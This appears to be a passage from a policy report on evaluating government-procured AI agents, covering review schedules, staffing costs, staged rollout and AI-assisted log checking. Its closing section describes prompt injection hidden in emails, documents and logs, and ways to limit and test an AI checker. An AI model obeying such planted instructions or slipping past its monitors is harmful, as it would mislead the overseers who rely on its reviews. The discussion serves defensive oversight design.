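- A full evaluation tests the agent thoroughly, including what it could do without its usual safeguards.
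- A policy review decides whether the government should have a new ability or use the agent in a new way.

In this example, the supplier releases a new model every four months and a minor update in each of the other months. Two of the new models cross a capability threshold that the government set before it bought the agent. The technical approval lasts 12 months and the policy approval lasts 24.

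| Month | What happens | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The government buys the agent | Full evaluation and policy review |
| 4 | A new model is slightly better at finding flaws | Light check |
| 8 | A new model can combine several flaws into one attack | Full evaluation |
| 12 | A new model arrives and the technical approval expires | Full evaluation |
| 15 | Another agency wants to use the agent on private companies' networks | Policy review |
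| 16 | A new model is faster but no more capable | Light check |
| 20 | A new model can spread through a network without human help | Full evaluation |
| 24 | A new model arrives and both approvals expire | Full evaluation and policy review |
| The other 18 months | A minor update | Light check |

The schedule assumes that the full evaluations in months 8 and 20 find no ability beyond what ministers approved. If one did, the government would need another policy review. The schedule also depends on the light checks, because a full evaluation comes too late if nobody notices that a model has crossed a threshold. The supplier should therefore have to report any large gain in the abilities that the thresholds cover, even if its own tests put the model just below a threshold.

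The next table estimates the work based on our assumptions, not measurements, of how many days each task takes. For example, we assume a full evaluation takes four people three weeks.

| Task | Number in 24 months | Person-days each | Total person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light check | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Full evaluation | 5 | 60 | 300 |
| Policy review | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| Weekly sample of the agent's work | 104 | 0.5 | 52 |
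| Total | | | 502 |

At 220 working days a year, that is slightly more than one full-time job. If the government fully evaluated every version, the evaluations alone would take 1,500 person-days and occupy the four testers for 75 of the 104 weeks.

### Who would do the work

A full evaluation needs four people with different skills at the same time, so one person can't do it alone. Agencies would do better to share a standing test team that moves from system to system. On the same assumptions, 50 high-risk systems would need about 57 full-time staff.

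Sharing results would reduce that number. Suppose the 50 systems run on five underlying models, and the team spends 40 of the 60 days in each full evaluation testing the model itself. If the team tested each model once and spent the other 20 days on each agency's version, it would need about 37 people.

Hiring these 37 people is likely to be harder than funding their salaries. At the top federal salary of about $250,000, they would cost roughly $9 million a year before overheads. But most technical posts pay no more than $195,200, while Mahmood cites median pay of over $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. GAO found that a shortage of data scientists and security experts delayed purchasing work at the US cybersecurity agency.

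Mahmood proposes a reserve of experts who could work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their private jobs, and NSPM-11 also calls for a reserve of outside AI talent. Each tester spends 15 days on a full evaluation, so a reservist could take part in eight a year. A reservist might end up testing a product made by their employer or its rival. Reservists should therefore disclose their financial interests and not test either company's products.

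### When speed is worth the risk

In DOD's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough" outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend.

There are some good reasons for speed. Mahmood warns that a delay of even a few months could make an AI purchase obsolete. Waiting can also be risky because staff keep using the old model, which may make more mistakes than the new one and be easier for an attacker to trick. If a rival army already has better tools, soldiers could die because of the delay.

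Basumallik and colleagues read the strategy as putting speed above everything else, and EPIC objects to the same priority in NSPM-11. Fast adoption also spreads faults faster. Suppose all staff receive a new version at once, and it gives one harmful answer in every 1,000 requests. If staff make 2 million requests a day and nobody notices the problem for 10 days, it will give 20,000 harmful answers.

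Releasing a model in stages would let DOD start using it almost as quickly while limiting the damage from a fault. If only 5% of staff receive a faulty model first, it will give 1,000 harmful answers in the time all staff would take to notice the fault. The smaller group might take longer to notice, but even after 30 days there would be only 3,000 harmful answers. This works for office tools, since people can usually correct a bad summary, but not for choosing military targets, since a strike on the wrong building can't be undone.

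The value of a delay therefore depends on what the review might prevent. If a month's wait for a full evaluation costs $2 million in lost benefits, and the evaluation has a 10% chance of finding a serious fault that the department can then fix, the wait is worthwhile when that fault would have cost more than $20 million. An assistant for drafting memos would rarely do that much damage, but a cyber or targeting system easily could. Hegseth's rule may be right for many of DOD's AI products but wrong for the most dangerous ones.

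### Can AI help with the reviewing?

AI could do much of the repetitive work. It could run the light checks, compare a supplier's documents for two versions of a model, and read far more of a system's logs than people can. The tool that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike already does similar work on targeting intelligence.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 answers in a month and 100 of them contain a serious error. An AI checker flags 90 of the bad answers, but it also flags 495 (5%) of the good ones. Reviewers would read 585 answers instead of 10,000, which at three minutes each would take 29 hours instead of 500. Most of the flags would be false alarms, and the checker would miss 10 errors. If reviewers also read 200 randomly chosen unflagged answers, they would have a 19% chance of finding at least one of those 10, so they would need several months of samples to learn what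 kind of error the checker overlooks.

A checker from the same supplier as the model it checks may make the same mistakes. Attackers could also mislead the checker through the logs it reads. Mahmood describes how they can hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in emails, documents and web pages, and a log could contain such instructions. The checker should therefore be able to flag a problem but not approve an update, change a log or switch off a test.

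Reviewers can test the checker by secretly adding 20 known errors to the logs each month. If it finds 18 one month and only 12 the next, they should stop relying on it until they know why. The cause could be an update to the checker's own model.
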